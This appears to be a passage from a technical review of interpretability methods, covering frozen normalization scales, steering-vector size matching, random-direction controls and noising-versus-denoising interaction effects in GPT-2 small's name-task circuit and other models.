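This growth could be an artefact of normalization. Ablating the three heads changes the LayerNorm divisors after them, and a smaller divisor enlarges the effect of every remaining head, whether or not it is a backup. Gong and colleagues therefore recorded every LayerNorm divisor in the unmodified run and reused those values in the ablated runs. To check the procedure, they first reused the recorded values in a run without ablation, which reproduced the original logits to within 0.001.

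They measured success by the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head of another kind, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Eight of the 141 candidates were known backups.

| | Scales recomputed | Scales frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of ranking a backup higher | 0.941 | 0.983 |
| Average growth, backups | 0.076 | 0.062 |
| Average growth, other heads | −0.001 | −0.030 |

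Freezing the means as well as the divisors gave a probability of 0.978.

With the scales frozen, the backup heads kept 81% of their growth, so rescaling did not create most of the backup signal. The other 19% depended on recomputed scales. Freezing also made the backups stand out more clearly, because the changes in scale had been raising the other heads' scores too. The 19% isn't comparable with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because Gong and colleagues calculate growth from squared changes across the whole output distribution.

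Another control tested whether any equally large disturbance would expose the same heads. Gong and colleagues chose, from 5,000 random sets of three heads, the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth and in how much removing them hurt task performance and changed the output. Ablating these sets instead gave probabilities of about 0.40 on average, slightly worse than chance. Neither control shows whether the backups actively compensate or were held back by a fixed influence that the ablation removed.

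Freezing the scales puts the model in a state that it never enters by itself. If an ablation would lower a scale from 4 to 3 but the researcher keeps it at 4, the normalized vector has a root mean square of 0.75 before the learned weights, whereas in an ordinary run it is always almost exactly 1. Later layers never received such vectors in training, and their nonlinear parts may respond to them in unusual ways. This hardly matters when an ablation changes the scale by 0.5%, but it could matter when a researcher removes a whole MLP or several heads at once.

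Freezing can also hide a real effect. With the final scale frozen, a confidence neuron would appear to do almost nothing, although it adjusts the intact model's confidence. It is therefore useful to run an ablation with and without frozen scales.

### Inserting a vector after the normalization

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) found a possible effect of normalization while studying steering vectors, which are fixed vectors added to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. They trained one vector at a time for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, and left the model's weights unchanged. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, both when the model samples each token from its predicted probabilities and when it always takes the most probable one.

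| Vector added to the output of | Random sampling | Most probable token |
|---|---|---|
| No layer | 14.3% | 24.8% |
| Layer 22 | 35.5% | 37.1% |
| Layer 23 | 20.9% | 31.4% |
| Layer 24 | 21.1% | 33.4% |
| Layer 25 | 38.2% | 40.8% |

To find out why layers 23 and 24 did so badly, Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at several points between the MLP of layer 24 and the MLP of layer 25. A vector inserted just after layer 25's input normalization recovered most of the lost accuracy. They concluded that passing through this normalization limits what a steering vector can do.

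A new vector was trained at each point, so the experiment compares the best vectors that training found and doesn't measure the gain of a single vector. Training may simply have worked less well when the vector had to pass through the normalization.

The normalization weakening the vector also can't be the whole explanation. The residual connection carries a vector from layer 24 past layer 25 unchanged. If the normalization only shrank the copy that layer 25 reads, the layer would hardly respond, and the vector would reach the layer's output almost as if the researchers had added it there. A vector added there reached 38.2%, so training at layer 24 should have been able to find one about as effective. More likely, either layer 25 responds to the vector in a way that interferes with it, or training failed to find a good one.

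The gap between layers 24 and 25 also shrinks from 17 percentage points to 7 when the model always picks the most probable token. Much of the deficit therefore comes from how widely the model spreads its probability rather than from which answer is most probable. Llama 3.1 8B, the other model in the study, had no similar dip between neighbouring layers. A more direct test would steer with the vector trained at layer 24 while freezing layer 25's input scale at its unsteered value.

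### Gain without recomputed scales

Recomputed normalization scales account for all of the error in direct logit attribution and some of the growth in backup heads' effects. They do not account for the errors of attribution patching in GPT-2 small, at least for patches to the whole residual stream.

Removing the normalization layers does not remove downstream gain, because later attention and MLP layers still respond to a change written to the residual stream. The constants that replace normalization also keep some of its effect. FakeLN starts with a larger divisor at layers where the residual stream has a larger norm, so a change of fixed norm still reaches those layers at a smaller size.

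Baroni and colleagues found that attribution patching gave very similar results across layers in the original GPT-2 small, the control and the model without LayerNorm. This suggests that recomputed scales are not the main reason that, on the name task, patches have larger effects at some layers and positions than at others. The evidence is indirect, because each estimate combines the gain with the size and direction of the patch. Comparing the gradient *g* at the same point in the control and the model without LayerNorm would show more directly how much of the gain depends on a scale that the model recomputes for each token.

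## Experiments that equalize the size of the intervention

Freezing a scale holds part of the network's response fixed. An experimenter can instead hold the written change fixed and let the response vary. Dividing the first-order formula by the length of the written change gives

$$\frac{\Delta m}{\|\delta\|}\;\approx\;\|g\|\cos\theta$$

If two small interventions have the same length, any difference between their effects comes from gain, direction, or both. Most of these experiments add a vector directly to the residual stream so that the experimenter can choose its length exactly.

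### The same length at six layers

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, studied why a model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly but fail on a reworded version. Their main model was Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers. For each failure, they compared the residual streams for the original and reworded questions at the prompt's last token. They then moved the reworded question's stream towards the original's and measured the change in the margin, which is the right option's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong options.

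The distance between the two versions of the stream varies by layer, so closing the same fraction of it at every layer would make edits of different lengths. For each of 72 failures, Hu and colleagues instead made a correction of the same length at each of six layers, one layer at a time. That length was half the smallest distance among the six layers, which was always the distance at layer 40.

| Layer | Mean improvement in margin |
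|---|---|
| 40 | 0.023 |
| 48 | 0.038 |
| 50 | 0.155 |
| 52 | 0.269 |
| 54 | 0.465 |
| 56 | 0.417 |

An edit of the same length had about 20 times as much effect at layer 54 as at layer 40. The effect was slightly smaller at layer 56 than at layer 54 (the 95% interval for the difference was 0.007 to 0.096), so it did not rise steadily towards the output.

In another experiment on the same 72 failures, Hu and colleagues closed half of the distance at layer 54, and the margin rose by 2.153. The equal-length edit at layer 40 also closed half of the distance, but it raised the margin by only 0.023. Without matched edit lengths, layer 54 would have looked about 94 times as effective as layer 40 instead of 20 times.

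If effects are proportional to the length of the edit, the remaining factor of about 4.6 is due to the longer edit at layer 54. Effects were nearly proportional to length in a larger set of 187 failures, where closing 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the distance at layer 54 raised the margin by 1.11, 2.27, 3.48 and 4.79, respectively.

The factor of 20 still depends on the direction of the edits as well as the gain. Each edit points from the reworded version towards the original at its own layer, and this direction may align better with the gradient at layer 54 than at layer 40. If the information that decides the answer reaches the last token only after layer 40, a correction at layer 40 would do little, however high the gain.

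Hu and colleagues therefore conclude only that the experiment localizes sensitivity to this particular correction. They do not claim to have found "a uniquely identified endogenous repair module", meaning a part of the model that makes such corrections by itself. They had already singled out layers 52 to 54 using the same questions, so the peak at layer 54 is not independent confirmation.

### The same fraction of the residual stream

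The other common approach sets the edit's length in proportion to the stream. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, used it to audit claims about concepts in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They added a vector for a concept such as Paris and measured how much more probable related words became, compared with words for a control concept such as Tokyo. The added vector was

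$$\delta = c\,\|h\|\,\hat d$$

where *h* is the stream at the chosen layer, $\hat d$ is the concept's direction with length 1, and *c* is the chosen fraction.

Researchers usually multiply a concept vector by a fixed number, so the size of the intervention relative to the residual stream differs between models. Across the Qwen3 models that Wu and colleagues compared, the unscaled vector was between 0.12 and 0.27 times as long as the stream, with no clear relation to model size. In a standard analysis with unscaled vectors, larger models seemed easier to steer. This trend was no longer significant when Wu and colleagues set the vector's length relative to the stream's and chose the layer and strength using a separate set of concepts. However, a better output measure also removed the trend, even with unscaled vectors, so unequal lengths alone did not create it.

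Absolute and relative matching can rank layers differently. This can happen, for example, when the residual stream vector is four times as long at a late layer as at an early one, but an edit has less effect per unit of length at the late layer.

| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the stream | 100 | 400 |
| Effect per unit of edit length | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Effect of an edit of length 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
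| Effect of an edit 10% as long as the stream | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The early layer ranks first when interventions have the same absolute length, and the late layer ranks first when they have the same length relative to the residual stream. Relative matching multiplies each layer's effect per unit of length by the stream's length at that layer, so it favours late layers in models whose stream grows with depth.

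The same reversal could occur between Hu and colleagues' two best layers. Layer 54 had 1.115 times the effect of layer 56, so relative matching would put layer 56 first if the residual stream were more than 11.5% longer there than at layer 54. For comparison, the stream in GPT-2 XL grows by about 9% over two layers.

Whether relative or absolute matching is better depends on the path under study. Relative matching equalizes how far a perpendicular edit rotates the next layer's input, while absolute matching equalizes the length of the edit that reaches the unembedding along the direct path.

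*Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) prefers absolute measures of change because a large shift in the logits can change a model's answer even if it is small relative to the logits. This is a good reason to measure the output in absolute terms, but it doesn't determine how to measure an edit that reaches later layers only after normalization.

Neither approach guarantees that an edit falls in the range where its effect is proportional to its length. Wu and colleagues found that the steering effect first rose with strength and then fell, as stronger edits degraded the model's output. The peak came at different strengths in different models, so the same fraction can be below the peak in one model and past it in another. Wu and colleagues caution that equal fractions may not be an "equal functional dose".

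### Random directions of equal length

Adding a random vector of the same length as the correction tests whether any change of that size would have the same effect. Hu and colleagues ran this test at layer 54, with eight random vectors for each of the 72 failures. They also tried random vectors perpendicular to the correction.

| Edit | Mean improvement in margin | Failures corrected |
|---|---|---|
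| Towards the original version | 2.153 | 51.4% |
| Random | 0.013 | 2.8% |
| Random, perpendicular to the correction | −0.005 | 1.6% |

The correction's effect clearly depended on its direction. But the tiny averages for random vectors are not evidence of low gain. In a stream with *d* dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and the gradient averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√*d*, or about 0.014 for 5,000 dimensions. Positive and negative effects therefore cancel in the average, whatever the gain. Their typical size does depend on it:

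$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\!\left[(\Delta m)^2\right]}\;\approx\;\frac{\|g\|\,\|\delta\|}{\sqrt d}$$

The spread in the effects of random edits could therefore show how gain differs between layers. Repeating the random edits at all six of Hu and colleagues' layers would help determine how much of the factor of 20 comes from gain and how much from direction.

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, studied how Llama-3.3-70B represents the expertise of its conversation partner, which it has to infer from the dialogue. At one layer at a time, they added the difference between the activations from two dialogues. They then used a trained classifier to measure how much of that difference appeared in the last layer, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The score was 0.01 for edits at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36, and above 0.90 from layer 40. Random vectors of the same length, added at many layers as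 a control, showed no comparable rise, so longer edits at later layers can't explain the pattern by themselves.

However, this rise does not measure gain, because the difference between the dialogues may vary in length across layers. The score must also approach 1 as the edit nears the last layer, because the classifier then receives the inserted difference almost directly.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) set the length of each edit to a fraction of the residual stream's length at the edited token. The researchers added a concept vector at one of ten tokens and asked the model which token they had altered. Three models named the right token in 44 to 66% of trials on average. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy stayed below the chance level of 10%. Some of this gap may be due to selection, because the researchers used the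 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials.

Random edits can also do more harm than edits in directions the model normally uses. Hu and colleagues found that random edits at layer 38 of Gemma 4 31B strongly disrupted previously correct answers, while corrections borrowed from other questions with the same type of rewording were much less destructive. A random control can therefore make a correction look more specific than it is.

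Hu and colleagues edited the output of attention layer 54 in Qwen3-32B. Each question's own correction fixed 16 of 37 failures, while random vectors fixed none in 148 trials. Corrections taken from other questions with the same answer letter were a stricter test, and they fixed 10 in 148.

This experiment matched more than the length of the edit. To match the length of the edited output as well, Hu and colleagues kept the part of the correction that lay along the original attention output and replaced only the perpendicular part. If *u* is the correction, *e* is the direction of the original output, and *p* is a perpendicular control direction of length 1, the control edit is

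$$v = (u\cdot e)\,e+\bigl\|u-(u\cdot e)\,e\bigr\|\,p$$

The control edit has the same length as *u*, and the edited output has the same length whichever of the two is added. If this construction were applied to the residual stream, the next RMSNorm would also divide both edited vectors by the same number.

### Comparing heads of similar size

Ablation removes whatever the component wrote, so the experimenter can't choose the length of the change. Researchers can instead compare a head with others of similar size, as Bektursun (2026) did in *Borrowed Geometry* with layer 26 of Gemma 4 31B. Bektursun placed this layer alone, with its weights frozen, inside a controller for a simulated robot task and trained small networks around it. Setting head 28 to zero lowered the success rate over 30 trials from 63.3% to 10.0%.

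Bektursun then found the three heads closest to head 28 on each of several measures. One measure was the norm of the output projection, the weight matrix that turns a head's result into the vector it adds to the residual stream.

| Matched on | Comparison heads | Their mean drop | Head 28's drop relative to theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation norm | 5, 8, 19 | 18.9 points | 2.8 times |
| Variation in activation | 5, 8, 19 | 18.9 points | 2.8 times |
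| Output-projection norm | 18, 22, 25 | 45.6 points | 1.2 times |

The first two rows contain the same three heads, so they count as one comparison. The last row suggests that large output weights might explain most of the damage from ablating head 28, but three heads are weak evidence. Ablating heads 18 and 25 caused drops of 60.0 and 56.7 points, both larger than head 28's, so ablating head 22 must have caused a drop of only about 20.

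A regression over all 32 heads in the layer also gave little support to the idea that output weights explain the damage. The predictors were the three measures in the table and a score for how strongly each head attends to matching words in English text. Together, these four predictors explained only 15% of the variance in damage, and none was significant.

Neither kind of matching ensures that two heads write equally long vectors, because what a head writes depends on both its activation and its output weights. Matching on the length of the written vector would be more direct. We would still learn little about gain from this comparison, because to first order, heads in the same layer share a gradient at each token.

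Researchers can use statistical adjustment instead of searching for matching heads. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrupted ordinary text and patched clean head outputs back into GPT-2 to test whether heads whose weights favour copying a token restored more of the model's performance. After adjusting for layer and for the combined norm of each head's value and output weights, it found a rank correlation between copying and restored performance of 0.73 for randomly replaced tokens and 0.51 for shuffled ones.

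Adjusting for layer removes average differences in gain between layers, so those differences can't explain the correlation. But the weight norm is only a rough stand-in for the size of a particular written change. Chan and colleagues don't claim that copying itself causes the recovery.

### Measuring growth through the layers

Changing a prompt also disturbs the residual stream, and researchers can track that disturbance across layers. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) used 677 pairs of mathematics problems that differed only in people's names or number format, such as "$5" and "5 dollars". It applied the unembedding after each layer and measured the divergence between the predictions for the two versions.

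In Mistral-7B, pairs in which the model's answer changed from right to wrong had 1.7 times the divergence of stable pairs at layer 4, and 9.9 times at the last layer. Han and colleagues also defined an amplification index. With $\Delta_l$ for the divergence at layer *l* and $l_0$ for the first layer at which the most probable token differs, the index is

$$\text{CAI}=\frac{1}{L-l_0}\sum_{l=l_0}^{L-1}\mathbf 1\,[\Delta_{l+1}>\Delta_l]$$

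It gives the share of later steps at which the divergence grows.

| Model | Answer became wrong | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.616 | 0.545 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.548 | 0.511 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.500 | 0.472 |

The differences were statistically significant but small, and the index ignores how much the divergence grows at each step. The ratio of 9.9 is also partly built in, since an answer can't change unless the final predictions differ. The divergence can grow without the disturbance getting longer, if later layers turn the disturbance towards directions that affect the logits.

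Hu and colleagues measured length directly, dividing the distance between the original and reworded streams at layer 54 by the distance at layer 52. For rewordings of the same question, the square of this ratio was 0.44 higher on average when the model failed than when it succeeded. The difference was still 0.35 in 38 pairs matched on prompt length and on the distance at layer 52, so the failures involved more growth, not just a larger initial disturbance. Most of the extra growth was perpendicular to the original disturbance, which means these layers did more than multiply it by a constant. Growth from layer 54 to layer 56 did not clearly differ between failures and successes.

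A large disturbance at a layer doesn't mean that correcting it there will help. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) found that typos and similar errors changed activations most at some layers, while restoring the clean activation worked best at others. In the models with the clearest patching results, the size of the change and the benefit of restoring the clean activation were negatively correlated across layers.

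Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) list downstream amplification as a confound of their own steering results. Their method, Neural FOXP2, edits features in a band of layers to make Hindi or Spanish the default language of LLaMA-3 8B. They warn that later layers can enlarge, rotate or shrink the edit, so a strong effect may partly be an artefact of those layers. They suggest three tests:

- Compare edits inside the chosen band of layers with edits outside it.
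- Track the edit's length and direction through the later layers.
- Check whether the effect is concentrated in the first three generated tokens.

Their results include a version of the first test. Edits inside the band raised the probability of Hindi tokens relative to English ones by 0.85, compared with 0.21 for edits outside it. This doesn't rule out amplification, because higher gain inside the band would produce the same pattern. The second test is more direct, especially if the researcher also checks how well the edit aligns with the gradient. The third would help with a different kind of amplification, in which a model that has produced a few Hindi words keeps writing in Hindi because those words become part of its input.

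### Direction and naturalness

Two disturbances can have the same length and grow by the same factor but have opposite effects on the answer. Hu and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-32B with 44 questions that the model answered correctly in one rewording and wrongly in another. They split the disturbance at layer 54 into a part along the layer-52 disturbance and a part perpendicular to it. They then changed the perpendicular part's direction to the one from the other rewording, without changing the length of either part.

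Using the direction from a successful rewording corrected 33 of the 44 failures, or 75%. Random directions that rotated the disturbance by the same angle corrected about 39%, so part of the benefit came from removing the harmful direction. In the reverse experiment, directions from failed rewordings made 34% of the right answers wrong, compared with about 1% for random directions.

Even an edit of ordinary length can produce an activation that the model would never produce by itself. The signed doses used to study self-repair reduce this problem compared with random vectors because they move an activation along the line between its values on two real prompts.

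An edit can also be unnaturally long. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) examined a published steering method that adds a vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector, which pushes activations far outside their natural range. Such an edit can change the answer through later computations that the feature never triggers in ordinary use. The paper concludes that such steering tests whether a feature can control behaviour, not whether the model normally uses it. If two layers were given equally large edits of this kind, the experiment would compare their responses to activations that neither normally receives.

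*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) includes a version of steering in which the edit is only as large as the natural difference between a correct prompt and a shuffled one. The edits in Hu and colleagues' six-layer comparison were also conservative in size, never covering more than half of the distance between two streams that the model itself had produced.

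## Patching the same component against two backgrounds

Two edits of equal length can still point in different directions, so matching their lengths doesn't isolate gain. Noising and denoising can avoid this problem if both use the same component and the same pair of prompts. They then swap the component between the same two activations, so their edits are the same vector with opposite signs. If the two swaps move the output by different amounts, the rest of the model must have responded differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues base their analysis of activation patching on this comparison.

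### Four runs of the model

The comparison needs four runs. The background is everything in the residual stream that the component doesn't write itself, such as the outputs of earlier layers and of the other heads in its layer. Later layers recompute their outputs from whatever mixture they receive. With *Y* for the output measure, the runs are:

| | Component corrupted | Component clean |
|---|---|---|
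| Background corrupted | $Y_{00}$, the corrupted run | $Y_{01}$, denoising |
| Background clean | $Y_{10}$, noising | $Y_{11}$, the clean run |

Each row gives one measurement of the component's effect, and the difference between the rows is the interaction effect:

$$\text{PIE}=Y_{01}-Y_{00},\qquad \text{noising effect}=Y_{11}-Y_{10}$$

$$\text{INT}=(Y_{11}-Y_{10})-(Y_{01}-Y_{00})$$

The noising effect is the pure indirect effect (PIE) plus the interaction term (INT). "Indirect" refers to the change of prompt, and "pure" means only that the background stays corrupted. The pure indirect effect still includes downstream gain, because later layers scale the component's output.

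Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these quantities in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts from the name task. Each corrupted prompt kept the sentence structure but used three unrelated names, as in "Alice and Bob went to the shop; Carol gave a drink to". The output measure was still the logit difference. For L9H9, which is head 9 in layer 9 and copies the right name to the last position, the averages were

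$$\underbrace{2.575}_{\text{PIE}}\;\underbrace{-\,2.281}_{\text{INT}}\;=\;\underbrace{0.294}_{\text{noising effect}}$$

The same written change had about 11% as much effect on the clean background as on the corrupted one. Copy suppression probably contributes to this difference, since the corrupted prompt has no "Mary" for the suppression heads to attend to.

The exact formula for a finite change expresses this in terms of gain. Let δ be the clean activation minus the corrupted one, and let $\bar g$ be the gradient averaged along the path between them. Then

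$$\text{INT}=\delta\cdot\left(\bar g_{\text{clean}}-\bar g_{\text{corrupted}}\right)$$

When a component favours the right answer, a positive interaction means that the rest of the model amplifies the component's output more on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one. Head L8H10, for example, has a pure indirect effect of 0.254 and a noising effect of 0.960, so its effect is almost four times as large on the clean background.

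However, the formula for the interaction is symmetric. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* interprets it in the other direction, as the change in the exposure's effect when the mediator changes. In a transformer, this is the amount by which the component's clean activation increases the effect of the clean background. The value alone doesn't determine whether the background amplifies the component or the reverse.

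### Constant gain is invisible

If everything after the component is affine, the output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the residual stream's coordinates. The weights are the gradient, so the gradient is the same on both backgrounds. Both swaps therefore have the same effect and the interaction is zero, however large the weights are. In the following examples, a component writes 2 units along the gradient.

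| Gain, corrupted background | Gain, clean background | PIE | Noising effect | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 | −4 |

The components in the first two rows write the same amount, but their effects differ by a factor of five, and neither has an interaction effect. The test also misses cancellation by a later layer if the layer cancels the same fraction of the component's output on both backgrounds. It detects only gain that depends on the background, so an interaction of zero doesn't mean that an effect size reflects the component's own contribution.

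Normalization can create an interaction even when later components don't respond to the swap. Suppose a component adds 4 units to the unnormalized logit difference, and the final normalization divides by 4 on the clean prompt and by 5 on the corrupted one. If the swap barely changes these divisors, the noising effect is 1.0, the pure indirect effect is 0.8, and the interaction is 0.2.

### The interaction as curvature

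Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derived what determines the size of the interaction. Let Ψ be the function that takes the residual stream just after the component to the output measure. Switching from the corrupted to the clean prompt changes the component's output by $\delta_M$ and the background by $\delta_B$. Starting from the corrupted stream *z′*, define

$$g(s,t)=\Psi(z'+s\,\delta_M+t\,\delta_B)$$

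where *s* and *t* run from 0 to 1. The four runs are the corners of this square. The pure indirect effect is the change in *g* as *s* goes from 0 to 1 with *t* = 0, and the noising effect is the same change with *t* = 1.

Each effect is the integral of the slope of *g* in the *s* direction. Their difference depends on how that slope changes as *t* increases, which is a second derivative. Integrating over the whole square gives

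$$\text{INT}=\delta_M^\top\,\bar H\,\delta_B$$

Here $\bar H$ is the average of the Hessian of Ψ, the matrix of second derivatives, over the parallelogram *P* that the four streams span. It describes how the gradient changes as the stream moves. A bound follows:

$$|\text{INT}|\;\le\;\|\delta_M\|\;\|\delta_B\|\;\max_{z\in P}\|\nabla^2\Psi(z)\|$$

The interaction is at most the length of the written change, times the length of the background's change, times the largest curvature anywhere between the four runs.

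Suppose the component writes *x*, the background supplies *y*, and the output is *x* + 0.5*xy*. As the prompt changes from corrupted to clean, *x* rises from 0 to 2 and *y* from 0 to 4. The pure indirect effect is 2 and the noising effect is 2 + 4 = 6, so the interaction is 4. This equals the bound, which is 2 × 4 × 0.5 = 4 because the curvature is 0.5 everywhere. In a real model the interaction can be far below the bound, because the two changes may lie in directions with little curvature, and positive and negative curvature can cancel in the average.

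The result requires Ψ to be smooth, which holds for softmax, LayerNorm, RMSNorm and the usual activation functions of current models. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the activations of six heads step by step from one value to the other and found that the interaction changed roughly linearly with the distance. The slope was negative for L9H9 and positive for L8H6, a head that helps steer attention away from the repeated name.

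The bound also explains why similar prompts tend to give small interactions, since both lengths are then small.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Before this analysis, researchers usually explained the gap between noising and denoising with logic gates. Heimersheim and Nanda call a component that needs both of its inputs an AND gate and one that needs only one of them an OR gate, and they read backup heads as OR gates. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, added the ADDER gate, in which inputs contribute independently. If an intact gate contributes 1 unit to the output, and an ADDER's two inputs contribute half a unit each, patching one input gives:

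| Gate | PIE (denoising) | Noising effect | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

An AND gate is an extreme case of gain that depends on the background, because the first input has no effect unless the second is clean.

Chen and colleagues classified connections between components in GPT-2 small by comparing the results of noising and denoising. They searched for one circuit with each method, then labelled connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. To check the labels, they removed one or two connections to the same component, 30 times for each component. For AND gates, removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little damage, and for ADDER gates, removing a second clearly increased the damage. AND gates mostly combined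 heads with different functions, while OR gates almost always combined heads with the same function.

These labels depend on the search's threshold. A connection with a noising effect of 1.0 and a denoising effect of 0.4 is AND if the threshold is 0.5 and ADDER if it is 0.3. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by giving the two circuits the same number of connections. But a gate label still can't represent a partial change in gain. L9H9 has a much smaller effect on the clean background. This pattern resembles an OR gate, except that the effect doesn't vanish.

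### Head groups in the name task

Wang and colleagues divided the 26 heads of their circuit into seven groups. In "John and Mary went to the shop; John gave a drink to", the groups work as follows:

- **Previous token heads** copy information about the first "John" to the token after it.
- **Induction heads** act at the second "John" and use that information to signal that the name is a repetition and where it occurred before.
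- **Duplicate token heads** send a similar signal by attending directly from the second "John" to the first.
- **S-inhibition heads** carry this signal to the last position and steer other heads away from "John" (S stands for the subject of the sentence).
- **Name movers**, including L9H9, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- **Negative name movers** are the copy-suppression heads of earlier experiments.
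- **Backup name movers** affect the output more strongly after a researcher ablates the name movers.

Wang and colleagues ran separate tests to support the labels they gave the heads. Name movers placed an average of 59% of their attention on the correct name. When given the encoding of a name, each had that name among its top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. S-inhibition heads passed on both the repeated name and its position, but the position had more influence on where the name movers attended. Ablating all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, which led the researchers to search for backup heads.

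The table averages the scores that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report for the heads in each group. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Group | Heads | PIE | INT | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | 1.49 | −1.43 | 0.07 |
| Backup name movers | 8 | 0.13 | −0.08 | 0.06 |
| Negative name movers | 2 | −1.23 | 0.19 | −1.04 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Induction | 4 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
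| Duplicate token | 3 | −0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Previous token | 2 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The name movers look almost irrelevant when measured by noising, as do the induction, duplicate token and previous token heads when measured by pure indirect effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the corrupted prompt has no repeated name for those last three groups to act on. It also contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so a signal that redirects the name movers can't make them copy either name. L9H9 has a large effect even on the corrupted background because its output already promotes "Mary" and doesn't need redirecting.

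These differences change which heads a researcher would select for a circuit. The 26 heads with the highest noising scores include 19 that Wang and colleagues identified, while the top 26 by pure indirect effect include 14. Only ten appear in both selections. L9H9 ranks 1st by pure indirect effect and 12th by noising, while the induction head L6H9 ranks 52nd by pure indirect effect and 8th by noising.

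Both selections miss the two negative name movers and one backup head because these heads have strongly negative scores. Ranking by absolute size would put them at the top, so they are missing because of how the ranking treats signs, not because of the background. Noising also misses the name mover L9H6 and three more backup heads.

### When the two rankings agree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings of all heads across several tasks and small models. The rank correlation ranged from 0.10 (almost no agreement) to 0.996 (almost perfect agreement).

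Much of the variation tracked how much the prompts differed, as the curvature bound would suggest. The paper's first version reported a correlation of 0.989 for a grammar task in which the corrupted prompt changed one word from singular to plural. For the name task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. Both name experiments used the same model and output measure, so changing the corrupted prompt was enough to change how well the rankings agreed.

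Toy models can make interactions seem rare. Tracr compiles short, human-written programs into transformer weights, and researchers test interpretability methods on the resulting models because they know how each program works. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found interactions near zero in 99 of 129 such programs. Much of the computation in these models is piecewise affine, meaning it is affine within each of several regions. If all four runs fall in one region, the interaction is exactly zero. A method could therefore perform well on most of these programs and still fail on a language model in which gain depends on the background.

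### Pairs and larger sets of components

The background in the four runs differs in everything the prompt affects. To find out which parts of it matter, a researcher can change one other component at a time. With *Y*(A) for the output of the clean run after noising component A, Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the cross-interaction of two components as

$$\text{xINT}(A,B)=Y(A)+Y(B)-Y(A,B)-Y(\varnothing)$$

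The cross-interaction between components A and B is the change in B's noising effect when A is already corrupted. S-inhibition head L8H6 has a noising effect of 1.214 alone and 1.844 when negative name mover L10H7 is corrupted, so their cross-interaction is 0.630. L10H7 comes two layers after L8H6, so corrupting it doesn't change what L8H6 writes, and the whole increase is due to a change in downstream gain. In the intact model, L10H7 therefore reduces the effect of L8H6 by about a third.

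A cross-interaction is harder to interpret when A comes before B. The cross-interaction between induction head L5H5 and head L8H6 is −0.503, so corrupting L5H5 reduces L8H6's effect to 0.711. But L8H6 reads a signal that L5H5 helps to produce, and it writes something different without that signal. The drop therefore combines a smaller change in what L8H6 writes with any change in gain.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, separated these two influences for S-inhibition heads and name movers. They changed the output of one S-inhibition head, but forced the name mover's output to chosen values instead of letting it respond. They then compared the name mover's effect with and without the change:

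$$T=Y(u,v)-Y(u,0)-Y(0,v)+Y(0,0)$$

*u* replaces the S-inhibition head's output, *v* replaces the name mover's, and 0 means that an output keeps its clean value. The formula has the same form as the interaction effect, but the two backgrounds differ in only one head's output.

Across 31 combinations of prompt and head pair, each tested with 256 combinations of replacement outputs, the name mover's effect changed by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. The median of the largest changes was 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met its size limits in all eight sentence templates. Kadu and colleagues still call the result exploratory because a planned comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

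One S-inhibition head therefore has little influence on a name mover's gain. L9H9's interaction of −2.281 must come mainly from other parts of the background, or from many parts changing together. In Wang and colleagues' account, S-inhibition heads act by changing what the name movers attend to and copy. Kadu and colleagues deliberately blocked that influence, so the result is compatible with this account.

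Ordinary single-head patching couldn't replace the two extra runs. A flexible formula fitted to single-head results had a typical error of 7.45 logits when used to predict *T*, whereas predicting zero gave an error of 0.010.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions (2026)* divides the interactions between pairs of heads in the name task into synergy, where the heads work together, and redundancy, where one can substitute for the other. The strongest synergy was between induction and S-inhibition heads (0.383, with redundancy of 0.003), and the strongest redundancy was between duplicate token and induction heads (0.226, with no synergy). These results fit the heads' roles, since S-inhibition heads use the output of induction heads, while duplicate token heads send much the same signal as induction heads.

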